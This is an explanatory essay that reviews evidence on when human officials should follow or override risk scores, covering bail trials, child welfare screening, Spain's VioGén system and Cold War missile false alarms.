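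Statewide averages also don't show the large differences between judges. In *Judging Risk*, Brandon Garrett and John Monahan found that Virginia judges varied greatly in how they used the tool. The judges they surveyed were divided over whether risk assessment belongs in sentencing.

### Pooling the observational studies

In 2019 Viljoen and her colleagues pooled 22 observational studies of what happened when agencies adopted risk tools. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give the main results as odds ratios of 0.63 for incarceration and 0.85 for reoffending. In an agency where half of the people had been going to jail and 30 percent had been reoffending, those ratios would mean a drop to about 39 percent going to jail and about 27 percent reoffending.

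Those would be worthwhile gains, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and Viljoen's team rated the evidence as weak. Agencies often adopt a tool as part of a wider reform, as Kentucky did. If a county introduces a score, hires more probation officers and tells its judges to jail fewer people, comparing the years before and after cannot separate the effects of the three changes.

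### A randomised trial in Dane County

A randomised trial avoids this problem. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release the person on a signature bond, which requires no money, or to demand cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses nine facts about the person's age and criminal history to produce scores for the risk of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a violent one. A formula chosen by the county turns these scores into a recommendation. In the trial, the judge received the scores and the recommendation only in randomly chosen cases.

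In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,891 first arrests, about 40 percent of the cases enrolled. When the judge had not seen the PSA's recommendation, the decision matched it almost 70 percent of the time, because the judge and the PSA relied on much the same facts. Seeing the recommendation raised agreement by about 5.6 percentage points. When they disagreed, the PSA usually recommended the harsher option.

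To find out whether the extra agreement improved decisions, the researchers had to overcome the selective labels problem, which here concerns the people given cash bail. Random assignment makes this possible, as invented figures for two groups of 1,000 cases illustrate.

| | Judge sees the recommendation | Judge does not see it |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, arrested again | 140 | 150 |
| Signature bond, not arrested again | 560 | 530 |
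| Cash bail | 300 | 320 |

Because the groups are random, each should contain about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. The judge gave signature bonds to 560 of them in the first group and 530 in the second, and needlessly demanded cash bail from the rest. The recommendation therefore prevented 30 of these needless demands, whatever the total is. It also prevented 10 releases that ended in a new arrest, so the judge made 40 fewer mistakes in 1,000 cases.

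This works only if the judge's decision is the only way the recommendation affects the arrested person, so the researchers did not tell arrested people whether the judge had seen a score.

In the real trial, seeing the recommendation made no significant difference to the overall rate of mistakes, to needless cash bail or to releases followed by a new arrest, including when men, women, white people and non-white people were considered separately. If, as the small change in agreement suggests, the recommendation changed about 6 decisions in 100, it could have prevented at most 6 mistakes, and only if every change was for the better. In 2023 Kosuke Imai and four colleagues had reached a similar conclusion from the same trial, with weak signs that the score made decisions about women less harsh.

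The trial took place in one county and used arrests to measure new crimes, and Ben-Michael and colleagues describe their results as interim. It is still much stronger evidence than a comparison of the years before and after a reform.

#### What if the score had decided?

The trial had no group in which the PSA made the decisions, but its data still put limits on how well the PSA would have done. Suppose the judge and the PSA disagree in 320 of 1,000 cases. In 200 of these, the PSA recommends cash bail and the judge gives a signature bond; 50 of these people are arrested again and 150 are not. In the other 120 cases, the judge demands cash bail and the PSA recommends a signature bond, so nobody knows how those people would have behaved with a signature bond.

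Following the PSA would have added 150 needless demands for cash bail in the first set and prevented at most 120 in the second, a net increase of at least 30. The effect on total mistakes depends on how many of the 120 people in the second set would have been arrested again after release. If none were, there would have been 30 more needless demands but 50 fewer releases followed by an arrest, or 20 fewer mistakes overall. If all 120 were arrested again, there would have been 220 more mistakes.

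The real results followed this pattern. Relying on the PSA alone would have led to substantially more needless cash bail than the judge's decisions did, while the difference in releases followed by an arrest was generally not significant. Which is better overall depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Ben-Michael and colleagues could conclude that the judge was better only if needless cash bail is at least 1.78 times as harmful as a release followed by an arrest. They considered ratios from 0.01 to 100 and found none at which the PSA was clearly better.

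They also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, an openly available language model, and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. It too would have imposed needless cash bail far more often than the judge. Llama 3 had no other details of the case, so this result is a poor guide to how a newer model would do with the whole file.

The PSA's result also depends on the county's formula, which sets how high the scores must be for a cash bail recommendation. A more lenient formula would have produced fewer of these recommendations without changing how the PSA ranks people. The trial therefore shows that Dane County should not have decided cases by this recommendation alone, but it doesn't show that the judge ranked people by risk better than the PSA did.

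### The same tool in Utah

A larger trial in four Utah counties tested the same tool with judges who were much stricter than its recommendations. The judges made the first bail decision from paper files, without a hearing. They had the charges, the arresting officer's short statement, any criminal history they chose to look up and, in a random half of the cases, the PSA. Imai and colleagues published results for 9,855 first arrests. Several figures below are calculated from their tables.

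| | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bail against a release recommendation, share of all cases | 52.7% | 46.1% |
| Cash bail, share of cases with a release recommendation | 80% | 72% |
| Released without cash bail, share of all cases | 18% | 24% |
| Decision matched the recommendation | 42% | 48% |
| Arrested for a new crime within two years | 16% | 17% |

The figure in the first row fell by 6.6 points, far too much to be due to chance with nearly 5,000 cases in each group. Agreement rose by about 6 points, almost exactly as much as in Dane County. But the judges still demanded cash bail from 72 percent of the people for whom they saw a release recommendation. The rate of new arrests differed between the groups by less than one point, which could easily be due to chance.

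Private information is unlikely to explain most of these overrides, because the judges didn't meet the defendants and had only a few documents. They probably set a lower threshold for cash bail than the people who designed the recommendation, or worried more about what would happen if they released someone.

### Child protection: explaining the score away

Court records show what judges decided but rarely why. For *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) transcribed recordings of 41 meetings in which teams of caseworkers in Douglas County, Colorado, discussed 207 reports of abuse or neglect and decided which to investigate.

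Some teams, chosen at random, could see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the authorities would remove the child from home within two years. The model used 460 facts from welfare and public benefits records, but nothing from the new report. Caseworkers discussed the family's history and the report and reached a view before they looked at the score.

Teams accepted scores that supported their decisions, and the researchers never saw anyone question such a score. Teams tended to ignore scores in the middle of the scale. One caseworker said of a 12, "That's a very neutral number for me."

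The scale probably encouraged this. A child with a score below 9 had less than a 5 percent chance of removal, while a child with a score of 20 had a 35 percent chance. One team, undecided about a report, saw a score of 8 and found it unhelpful, although it meant removal was unlikely. The screen also displayed the percentages, but the caseworkers discussed only the score.

When caseworkers disagreed with a score, they usually looked for faults in the tool instead of reconsidering their own judgement. They said it gave too much weight to old records or to particular problems such as drinking, and included nothing about the present situation. Some of these objections were sound. In one case a child had been injured in a fight with her mother, and the model had no information about the injury. The caseworkers were right to consider such evidence alongside the score. But the tool left out the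 new report in every case, and they looked for these faults only when they disliked the result.

Across the transcripts, the researchers found no significant association between scores and decisions. They identified two decisions that a score had changed, both towards investigation. In one, a score of 16 made the team reconsider a report of physical abuse that lacked important details. In the other, a score of 20 led the team to contact colleagues who already had an open case about the child.

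The study covered so few reports that it could have missed a modest effect. The recordings date from soon after the tool's introduction, when caseworkers had only three hours of training and knew researchers were watching. In a larger trial in the same county, which Eiermann and colleagues cite, caseworkers with scores were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk cases and no less likely to investigate low-risk ones.

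Scores made more difference in Northampton County. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, report a randomised evaluation of 4,752 child referrals over 14 months. Supervisors deciding which cases needed closer attention received the score alongside the usual records. Children at the highest predicted risk were more likely to enter foster care or receive services, while little changed for the others. Later reports of maltreatment fell. This is good evidence that a score can change decisions and may protect children, although reports may have fallen partly because children in foster care had less contact with the people who would have reported their families.

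Other studies, without random assignment, also find some effect. *Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact* (Eiermann 2024) used data from 121 counties in eight states and found that adopting risk scores reduced confirmed maltreatment among investigated children by about 1 percent. The reduction was concentrated among lower-risk children and among black and Hispanic children. Rittenhouse (2026) found that a screening tool in Allegheny County narrowed the gaps between black and white children in investigations and removals from home.

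### VioGén: officers who rarely change the rating

Spain's police use scores on a much larger scale. Since 2007 the Interior Ministry has run VioGén, a system for assessing the risk to women who report violence by a current or former partner. An officer answers a standard list of questions about the violence, the man and the woman's circumstances, and the software calculates a risk rating. For most of the system's history there were five ratings, from "unappreciated" (no particular risk detected) to "extreme". Each rating comes with a set of police measures, from advice and occasional contact to constant protection. Officers can raise the rating but not lower it.

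In 2022 the Eticas Foundation, which audits algorithms, reported that officers kept the automatic risk rating in about 95 percent of cases. Eticas studied the system from outside, using public data and interviews, so it could not test the software directly.

In 2024 Adam Satariano and Roser Toll Pifarré examined VioGén for The New York Times. They described Lobna Hemid, who told police near Madrid in 2022 that her husband had beaten her. The software rated her risk as low, and he stabbed her to death seven weeks later. The journalists reported that partners or former partners had killed at least 247 women since 2007 after a VioGén assessment. In a judicial review of 98 of those killings, 55 of the women had received one of the two lowest ratings.

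The ratings still appear to have had some predictive value. The newspaper reported that 83 percent of the 92,000 active cases were in the lower risk groups. If the same share held when the killings took place, those groups contained 83 percent of the women but 56 percent of the deaths, and a woman with a higher rating was nearly four times as likely to be killed as a woman with a lower one. This comparison is rough because the two figures cover different periods. Police protection may also have prevented some deaths among women with high ratings, which would make the ratings look less accurate than they were.

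The figures for ordinary violence, which is far more common than killing, are more worrying. About 14 percent of women with a low rating and 8 percent of those with the lowest later reported further harm, so an officer who reads "low" as "safe" would sometimes be wrong.

### Why police in Spain agree more than judges do

Part of the 95 percent agreement rate would exist even if officers never deferred to the rating. The Dane County judge agreed with the PSA in nearly 70 percent of cases without seeing it. A Spanish officer also answers the questions that produce the rating. If she is worried about a woman, she may answer questions she is unsure about in a way that raises the rating, and this would count as agreement. Her answers also include much of what she knows, so she may have little other information to justify changing the rating. Measuring how much the ratings influence officers would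 require a comparison group who make their own assessments before seeing the rating.

The ban on lowering a rating also removes some disagreement. It cannot be the whole explanation, because Utah judges departed from the PSA mostly in the stricter direction too, and did so in about half of all cases. A difference in workload may explain more. When a Spanish officer raises a rating, her colleagues have to make more calls and visits. When a judge demands cash bail, the jail and the defendant bear most of the burden. But lack of time alone does not produce deference, since Kentucky judges decided in a few minutes by telephone and still often ignored the recommendation.

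*Liability* could push officials either to override a score or to follow it. A judge is more likely to be blamed for releasing a man than for jailing him, which gives her a reason to override a recommendation to release. An officer who keeps a low rating can say he followed the ministry's procedure if the woman is hurt. In Douglas County, caseworkers once worried that a supervisor would reverse their decision because of the score. But the Dane County judge was usually more lenient than the PSA, so fear of blame does not determine every decision.

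Training may affect how easily officials find reasons to disagree with a score. The caseworkers in Douglas County had learned in their three-hour training session that the score ignored the current report, and they used this as a reason to dismiss the score. Nobody has compared training across these agencies, so it is not known how much of the difference training explains.

The clearest difference is the *default*, the decision that stands if the official does nothing more. In Spain it is the software's rating, which determines the protective measures. In Douglas County it was the caseworkers' own view, because they reached it before they saw the score. Judges in Utah and Dane County had to choose a form of release in every case, whatever the PSA recommended. Albright's results partly support this explanation. Kentucky judges changed their decisions when the law gave them a recommended outcome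 for the same risk levels, but many still ignored it.

When the Interior Ministry introduced a revised system, VioGén 2, in 2025, it abolished the "unappreciated" rating, so every woman with an active case now has at least a low rating and the measures that come with it. Officers change only about 1 rating in 20, so raising the lowest default rating probably affects more women than all of their overrides.

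## When does human judgement improve on a score?

In 1954 Paul Meehl gave what became the standard example of a justified override. A sociologist has an equation that predicts whether people will go to the cinema, and it gives a professor a 90 percent chance of going tonight. If the professor's doctor then tells the sociologist that the professor has just broken his leg, any sensible sociologist would override the prediction.

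There is nothing wrong with the equation. Broken legs are so rare that the sociologist's sample probably contained none, so he could not estimate how much they matter. But he doesn't need data to know that a man who has just broken his leg will probably stay at home.

Broken-leg cases also occur in threat assessment. A man with a high ODARA score may have had a stroke that left him unable to walk. Another man with a low score may have bought petrol and told his brother that he will burn down his former partner's house tonight. ODARA has no item for either fact, but each is nearly enough on its own to decide the assessment.

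The more accurate a tool is, the stronger a fact must be to justify reversing its prediction. Suppose a tool makes yes-or-no predictions and is right 70 percent of the time, so the odds that it is right are 70 to 30. An officer should reverse its prediction only if a fact about the case is more than 2.3 times as common in cases where the tool is wrong as in cases where it is right. If the tool is right 90 percent of the time, the fact has to be more than nine times as common. A weaker fact may still justify adjusting a probability.

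### Why people see too many broken legs

In 1957 Meehl asked when clinicians should use their heads instead of the formula, and answered "very seldom". In a 1989 article, Dawes, Faust and Meehl reported that clinicians who could depart from a formula's conclusion found too many exceptions, so their wrong changes outnumbered their right ones. They thought more cautious clinicians might beat the formula, but nobody had tested this properly.

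Every case includes something that the formula leaves out. A man may cry during the interview, have a new girlfriend or have started going to church. An officer can easily think of a reason any of these would make him safer, but she doesn't know how often men like him went on to attack someone anyway. She also rarely gets the prompt feedback that people need to develop reliable intuition.

An officer who overrides a tool too often can make its predictions less accurate overall, even if some of her overrides are justified. Suppose a tool is right about 700 of 1,000 men. In 20 of the cases there is a real "broken leg", a decisive fact that the tool doesn't take into account, and the tool is right about only 1 of those men. If the officer reverses the tool's prediction for just these 20, she gains 18 correct predictions. But if she also reverses it for 180 men about whom the tool is right 70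 percent of the time, she loses 72. She ends up with 646 correct predictions, 54 fewer than the tool alone.

### Comparing judges with an algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) measured how well real overrides work, using 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large city on the east coast of the United States between 2016 and 2020. For each case, the judge received a report with two risk scores, a recommendation to release or detain the defendant, and facts that the algorithm did not use, such as details of the charges and whether the defendant was homeless. Judges generally decided from this report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes. They overrode 12 percent of the recommendations to release and 54 percent of the recommendations to detain.

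The researchers wanted to know how many of the released defendants missed court or were arrested again before their case ended, which they called misconduct. A strict judge may have a low misconduct rate just because she releases few people. They therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate:

effect of overrides = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at the judge's release rate

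If a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, those 80 are compared with the 80 who have the lowest scores. The number is the same, so any difference in outcomes must come from whom she released.

The 80 with the lowest scores will include some people she jailed, and there is no record of how they would have behaved if released. The researchers estimated this from other judges' cases, as Kleinberg's team did in New York. They could do so because the court assigned cases more or less at random within each shift and other judges released nearly all of the people with low scores. Where no judge released everyone below a given score, the researchers plotted the misconduct rate among the people each judge released against that judge's release rate, then extended the line to a release rate of 100 percent.

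Suppose 14 of the 80 people this judge releases (17.5 percent) commit misconduct, and her colleagues' cases suggest that 12 of the 80 lowest-scoring people (15 percent) would have done so. Her overrides have then raised the misconduct rate by 2.5 percentage points.

The real average was close to this. Overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 points, and about 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm. An estimated 69 percent did worse than if they had released people at random, though this figure has a wide margin of error. Of the people the judges released, 15.9 percent committed misconduct, compared with an estimated 14.7 percent if the judges had released everyone. If that estimate is right, only about 9 percent of the people they jailed would have committed misconduct if released, which would make this group much safer on average than the people the judges let out. The 9 percent is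 rough, because a small error in the 14.7 percent would change it a lot.

These estimates depend on the extended lines. When the researchers extended them only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best case for the judges beyond that point, at least 87 percent of judges still did worse than the algorithm. The judges also didn't seem to be sacrificing accuracy to prevent the worst crimes, because the result was almost the same when the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. The law in this city also required judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so they had less reason than Virginia's sentencing judges to depart from a score on other grounds. Angelova and colleagues published the study in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025.

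### The judges who did better

About 10 percent of judges beat the algorithm, though with so few judges, the true share could be anywhere from close to zero to 20 percent. Luck does not explain all the differences between judges. Each extra point of misconduct predicted from the first half of a judge's cases went with about 0.7 points of actual misconduct in the second half.

To find out what the better judges did differently, the researchers split all the judges into a stronger and a weaker group. Overrides lowered misconduct by 1.5 points in the stronger group and raised it by 3.5 points in the weaker. Because the researchers sorted the judges by their results, these averages may exaggerate the gap between them.

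The stronger judges overrode the algorithm at least as often as the weaker ones and had no more experience. The two groups differed little in sex, race or politics, although former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the stronger group. Both groups treated the algorithm's inputs in much the same way.

The researchers built a model of each group's decisions from those facts. The weaker judges did worse than the model of their own decisions, as Lewis Goldberg's clinicians had in 1970, but the stronger judges did better than theirs. The stronger judges' *C* in the lens model was above zero, which means their departures from their usual pattern reflected insight.

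The weaker judges were less willing than the stronger ones to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, though neither fact was a good predictor of misconduct. They were more willing to release people charged with violence against an adult, though that charge did predict misconduct. They also reacted to irrelevant events. After a judge in the weaker group heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial, her release rate for other defendants fell by an average of 5.6 points over the next four shifts. The stronger judges' release rates showed no clear change.

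The researchers also asked 28 of the judges what they considered when setting money bail. Stronger judges gave more weight to mental health, drug problems and whether the defendant could afford to pay. Weaker judges gave more weight to race.

Release conditions may also help explain the stronger judges' results. These judges were 9 points more likely to attach drug or alcohol conditions to a release and 13 points more likely to order supervision. If treatment and supervision prevented some misconduct, the people they released would have lower misconduct rates even if the judges were no better at telling who was dangerous.

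### Overrides that raise the rating

Probation officers in Canada and elsewhere use the Level of Service tools, a family of checklists that place people in risk levels according to their total score. Officers can then override the score by moving someone to a different level. In 2012 Stephen Wormith and two colleagues studied these overrides in Ontario, and in 2018 Jean-Pierre Guay and Geneviève Parent studied them among 3,646 offenders in Quebec. In both studies officers mostly moved people to a higher risk level, and the adjusted levels predicted reoffending less well than the original ones. In Ontario, officers used overrides especially often for people convicted of sexual offences.

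An invented example shows how this can lower accuracy. A tool rates 100 people high risk, of whom 50 reoffend, and 100 people low risk, of whom 10 reoffend. An officer moves 30 of the low-risk people to the high-risk group because their crimes were frightening, and 3 of those 30 reoffend. The high-risk group now has 130 people, of whom 53 reoffend, so its rate has fallen from 50 to 41 percent. The rate in the low-risk group is still 10 percent, so her change made the high-risk rating less accurate without improving the low-risk rating.

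She may have confused how serious a crime was with how likely the person is to offend again. Or she may understand the difference and want closer supervision for anyone whose next crime could be terrible. That can justify a lower threshold for supervision, but if she raises the rating instead, the next person to read the file will think the man is more likely to reoffend than he is.

Caution of this kind can't explain all the harm in the bail study, because judges overrode recommendations in both directions. They released defendants against advice in about 9 percent of all cases and detained defendants against advice in about 10 percent.

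### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

People can do much better when the score is wrong. In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave its child welfare hotline staff a score from 1 to 20 to help them decide which reports to investigate. If a child's predicted risk of removal from home was in the top three bands, the screen labelled the case a mandatory investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

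The county later discovered that some database searches had wrongly returned zeros, so the tool had sometimes calculated scores as if parts of a family's history did not exist. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova recalculated the scores, compared them with the scores staff had seen, and found that most of the errors were small.

Staff paid some attention to the tool. They investigated about 45 percent of reports both before and after its introduction, but among cases with a correct score high enough for the mandatory label, the share investigated rose from 58 to 71 percent.

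Staff also often made the right decision when the score was wrong. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those whose true score was higher, and about 30 percent of the others. After investigating, the agency opened a case for more than half of the families with understated scores, compared with 15 percent of the others. Staff investigated 66 percent of all reports that the screen labelled mandatory, but only 57 percent of those that should not have had the label. They were worse at spotting overstated scores lower on the scale.

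De-Arteaga and her colleagues could not test why the staff did so well, but they point out that staff heard the call and could open the family's records themselves. Staff had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. Someone hired later might not know how to read the raw records, or might not bother.

This is different from a broken leg, because the correct formula already used much of the information that the staff needed, and the fault had removed some of it. The study therefore shows that people with their own access to the facts can limit the damage from a faulty score, but not that they would improve on a working one. The staff did not need to notice the fault, since anyone who read the records and gave the score only modest weight would have made many of the same corrections.

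### A randomised trial in Colorado

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, report stronger evidence that people can use a working score well. They ran a randomised trial with 4,681 children in a large Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday to decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For a random half of families, the teams could see a score from 1 to 20 for each child's risk of removal from home. The tool had an AUC of 0.76 and, as in Douglas County, used none of the information in the new report.

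Grimon and Mills measured harm with statewide hospital records, which do not depend on what the agency decided to investigate. Children in the group with scores had 21 percent fewer hospital visits for injuries, about 13 per 100 children compared with about 17 in the other group. If the score had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 7 times in 100. In a January 2025 draft, they had put the difference at 29 percent.

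An index that combined six kinds of hospital visit also fell, by 0.05 standard deviations. This result just passed the usual test of statistical significance, but the researchers had chosen only the six components in advance, not the index. Visits in which doctors confirmed maltreatment were too rare to show a clear effect. The trial is promising because all six components moved in the right direction, but the result needs confirmation in another trial.

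Workers consulted the score in at least 73 percent of cases, yet they did not investigate more often or become more likely to investigate children with high scores. They seem to have chosen better among children with similar scores. When workers could see the score, the children they decided not to investigate had less serious hospital records afterwards. Investigators also found existing injuries in about 11 percent of the children they visited, compared with 6 percent without the score.

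In their meeting notes, teams that had the score wrote more about siblings, custody, and what was new in the family's situation. Almost all of the reduction in harm came from complicated cases, such as those in which teams expressed uncertainty in their notes. The score may have helped by saving teams some of the work of piecing together a family's history, leaving them more time for the new report. But the same thing might have happened if the screen had simply reminded them to think about the family's past.

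Some workers may also have considered whether an investigation would help, which a risk score does not predict. Children with a score of 20 often have a long history with the agency, and 30 percent of them had already had an investigation in the previous year, so another might add little. In Imai and colleagues' terms, the workers may have been looking for preventable cases.

In Northampton County, by contrast, Baron and colleagues found that the scores mainly changed decisions about the children at highest risk. So a score may help officials identify the people at highest risk, or help them think about everyone else.

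Grimon and Mills also estimated what would have happened if the agency had investigated the 30 percent of children with the highest scores. Even with assumptions that favoured this policy, the teams with scores did slightly better under realistic estimates of how much an investigation helps, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial gives stronger evidence that the score helped the workers than that their judgement improved on it.

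### Why the studies disagree

Social workers had far more to add than the bail judges. In Colorado the tool left out the new report, so the workers had important information about every child that the tool had not used. Most bail judges had a short written report and a few minutes, and the algorithm had already used most of the useful facts.

The results from the bail study and Dane County are harder to reconcile. In Dane County, the tool's recommendations would have led to more needless cash bail than the judge's decisions did. Grimon and Mills note that the Dane County data cover only one judge. That judge could be among the 10 percent who beat an algorithm. The two studies also involved different tools and outcomes. Angelova and her colleagues counted missed court dates and new arrests among people who were released, while the Dane County comparison also counted needless cash bail.

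The two methods can produce opposite results even for the same judge and the same outcome. In this invented example, 20 of 100 defendants would be arrested again if released without cash bail.

| Who decides | Released without cash bail | Released and arrested again | Needless cash bail | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 80 | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Tool, at the county's threshold | 60 | 8 | 28 | 36 |
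| Tool, at the judge's release rate | 80 | 13 | 13 | 26 |

In this example, the judge makes fewer mistakes than the county's recommendations, which is the comparison used in Dane County. The tool does better than the judge when both release the same share of people, which is the comparison Angelova and her colleagues used. Both findings are correct because the tool ranks people better than the judge does, but the county has set its threshold too low. The remedy here would be to change the threshold, not to rely on the judge's overrides.

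### Testing whether an expert knows something extra

An agency that wants to allow overrides should find out whether its own staff have useful private information. Rohan Alur and five colleagues devised a test for this in *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023). It starts from the assumption that the expert adds nothing:

*Y* ⊥ *Ŷ* | *X*

Here *Y* is the outcome, *Ŷ* is the expert's prediction and *X* is the set of recorded facts. The formula means that among people with the same recorded facts, the expert's predictions are unrelated to the outcomes.

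The researcher pairs people whose records are identical or nearly identical. For each pair, a coin toss decides whether to swap the expert's two predictions. If the expert knows nothing beyond the record, the swaps should make her predictions no worse on average. The researcher repeats the coin tosses many times and counts how often the swapped predictions are at least as accurate as the original ones. If this happens in only 9 of 999 repetitions, the expert probably knows something that isn't in the record.

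Suppose an officer has predicted whether each of several hundred men will assault a partner again. In 40 pairs of men with the same answers on the ODARA form, only one man assaulted a partner again, and she had predicted an assault by only one of the two. Guessing would pick the right man in about 20 of these pairs. If she picked him in 30, the probability of doing at least that well by guessing would be about 1 in 900.

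Alur and his colleagues applied the test to emergency doctors deciding whether to admit patients with bleeding in the stomach or gut. The doctors used information that a standard risk score left out, even though the score was arguably more accurate than they were. So an expert can pass this test and still do harm by overriding the score. It may be better to record the expert's prediction and let a formula combine it with the other facts. In a 2024 study of X-ray readings, Alur, Manish Raghavan and Devavrat Shah found that they could identify in advance the nearly 30 percent of patients for whom human judgement could improve an algorithm's predictions.

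The test is harder to use in threat assessment because it needs outcomes for both people in a pair, and detention or police visits can hide what a man would otherwise have done. An agency could reduce the problem by having officers record their predictions before anyone decides what to do, and then comparing only men it treated the same way.

Such a test would also need a lot of cases. An officer who picked the right man in 60 percent of such pairs would have useful private information, but the test would need about 150 pairs to have a good chance of detecting it. Few officers will assess that many suitable men, so most agencies could test their officers only as a group. A group result would hide differences between officers like those between the bail judges.

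## What happens when there are only minutes to decide?

An officer watching for a missile attack may have only a screen and a few minutes, while the social workers in Colorado had a new report to read and colleagues to discuss it with. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by two senators to the Senate Armed Services Committee (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), put the flight time of a Soviet land-based missile at about 30 minutes. A missile fired from a submarine could arrive sooner. After one false report of a submarine missile off Oregon, William Odom, a White House military aide, said he had wondered "how to use the remaining four or five minutes" (National Security Archive, *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call*).

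False alarms were routine. American satellites detected missiles by the heat of their engines, and other things on the ground and in the atmosphere can look similar. Hart and Goldwater counted 78 conferences in 1979 at which duty officers evaluated a possible threat to North America, and another 69 in the first half of 1980. None of the 147 involved a real attack. An officer who dismissed every warning would have been right each time, but would also have dismissed a real attack if one had come.

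### Three screens and one source

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, showed a full-scale Soviet missile attack. The same attack appeared at the Pentagon and at the Strategic Air Command, which controlled American bombers and land-based missiles. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) points out that because several command posts could see the attack, it did not look like a local fault. The pattern also matched what the operators would have expected from an all-out attack.

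According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without the president aboard. Bomber crews boarded their planes. The Union of Concerned Scientists reports that six minutes later, satellite data had not confirmed any incoming missiles, and the country's leaders decided not to retaliate.

The attack on the screens was a simulation. The GAO, Congress's audit agency, said test data had entered the live warning system by accident. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), told the head of the Air Force that investigators could not reproduce the exact failure, and left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

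The odds formula used earlier for rare attacks shows why the satellites mattered more than the number of screens. Suppose the satellites would show nothing in 1 percent of real attacks of this size and in 99 percent of false alarms. If an officer puts the chance of an attack at 50 percent and then learns that the satellites show nothing, she should lower her estimate to 1 percent. A second or third screen fed by the same computer shows the attack whether or not it is real, so it should not change her estimate, even though the agreement can feel like more evidence.

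### A faulty chip

The next serious alarm was easier to recognise as false. At about 2:26 in the morning on 3 June 1980, a screen at the Strategic Air Command showed two missiles launched from submarines, and eighteen seconds later it showed more. Staff called NORAD, where nobody had any sign of a launch. The duty controller still ordered bomber crews to board their planes and start the engines. The screen cleared, then showed launches of land-based missiles. Later, a screen at the Pentagon showed missiles launched from submarines.

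Within minutes, staff at all the command posts concluded that the data were false. Hart and Goldwater give three reasons: the sensors had detected nothing, the displays did not follow the sequence of a real attack, and the numbers differed between command posts. Staff could check the sensors because the satellites and the main radar for submarine-launched missiles sent data directly to every command post, as well as through NORAD's computers.

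The fault was in the equipment that sent NORAD's messages. NORAD constantly tested its lines by sending messages in the format of a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. A failing 46-cent circuit replaced some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's staff could not see what their equipment was sending. Three days later, they ran the system the same way to find the fault. The false missiles reappeared, and bomber crews started their engines again.

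NORAD then stopped using test messages that resembled an attack warning and added a screen that showed its outgoing messages. The Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that, in most conditions, they should compare NORAD's data with the sensors' data before alerting the crews.

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the people in the system had acted as they should, and that the country had not been close to nuclear war. Starting the bombers' engines did little harm if the alarm was false and could have saved the planes if it was real, so it made sense at a much lower probability of attack than firing a missile would. But even a precaution can be dangerous if the other side sees it. After the 1979 alarm, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to President Carter that such errors were "fraught with a tremendous danger".

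The senators also noticed confusion after staff decided that the data were false. The Pentagon's duty officer called a higher-level conference to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. This set off preparations to launch the Pacific Command's airborne command post, which took off after NORAD's commander confirmed there was no attack.

The best-known story about these alarms is secondhand, and its date is uncertain. Robert Gates, a former CIA director, retold it in his memoirs after hearing it from Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser. According to Gates, Odom woke Brzezinski to tell him that about 250 Soviet missiles were coming, then rang back and put the number at 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling the president when Odom rang a third time to say that other warning systems had detected nothing. The National Security Archive dated the call to November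 1979 in its 2012 account, but Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980.

### Petrov's educated guess

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet warning centre near Moscow when a satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile. It then reported four more. His instructions were to pass the warning to his commanders. He recalled in an interview that he only had to pick up the phone but "couldn't move", according to WGBH's *Stanislav Petrov, the Man Who Saved the World, Dies at 77* (2017). He decided the warning was a false alarm.

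He later gave reasons much like those of the American officers in 1980. His training had taught him to expect a massive attack, and five missiles made no sense as the start of one. He knew the satellite system was new and did not fully trust it. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* adds that ground-based radar, which he considered more reliable, showed nothing unusual.

The radar evidence was probably weaker than it sounds. Radar could detect missiles only once they had risen above the horizon, minutes after the satellites would have seen the launch, so at first it would have shown nothing even in a real attack. His distrust of the satellites was reasonable, but by itself it would also have led him to reject a true warning. The small number of missiles was the best evidence he had when the alarm began, but it relied on the assumption that the Americans would never start with a limited strike.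 In November 1979 the same reasoning would have led to the wrong conclusion, because the simulated attack was as large as a real one.

Petrov called the decision partly an educated guess, according to Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It*. It also reports that investigators traced the alarm to one satellite, Cosmos 1382. Most of what we know about his reasoning comes from interviews he gave years later, when he knew he had been right.

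These cases are encouraging, but they are all false alarms. Nobody knows how often the same officers would have dismissed a real attack, because there has never been one. Hart and Goldwater raised a similar question, asking whether staff could have dealt with a real attack that followed a burst of false data. Luck may also have helped. The political scientist Scott Sagan has argued that the American alarms could have ended worse if they had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis.

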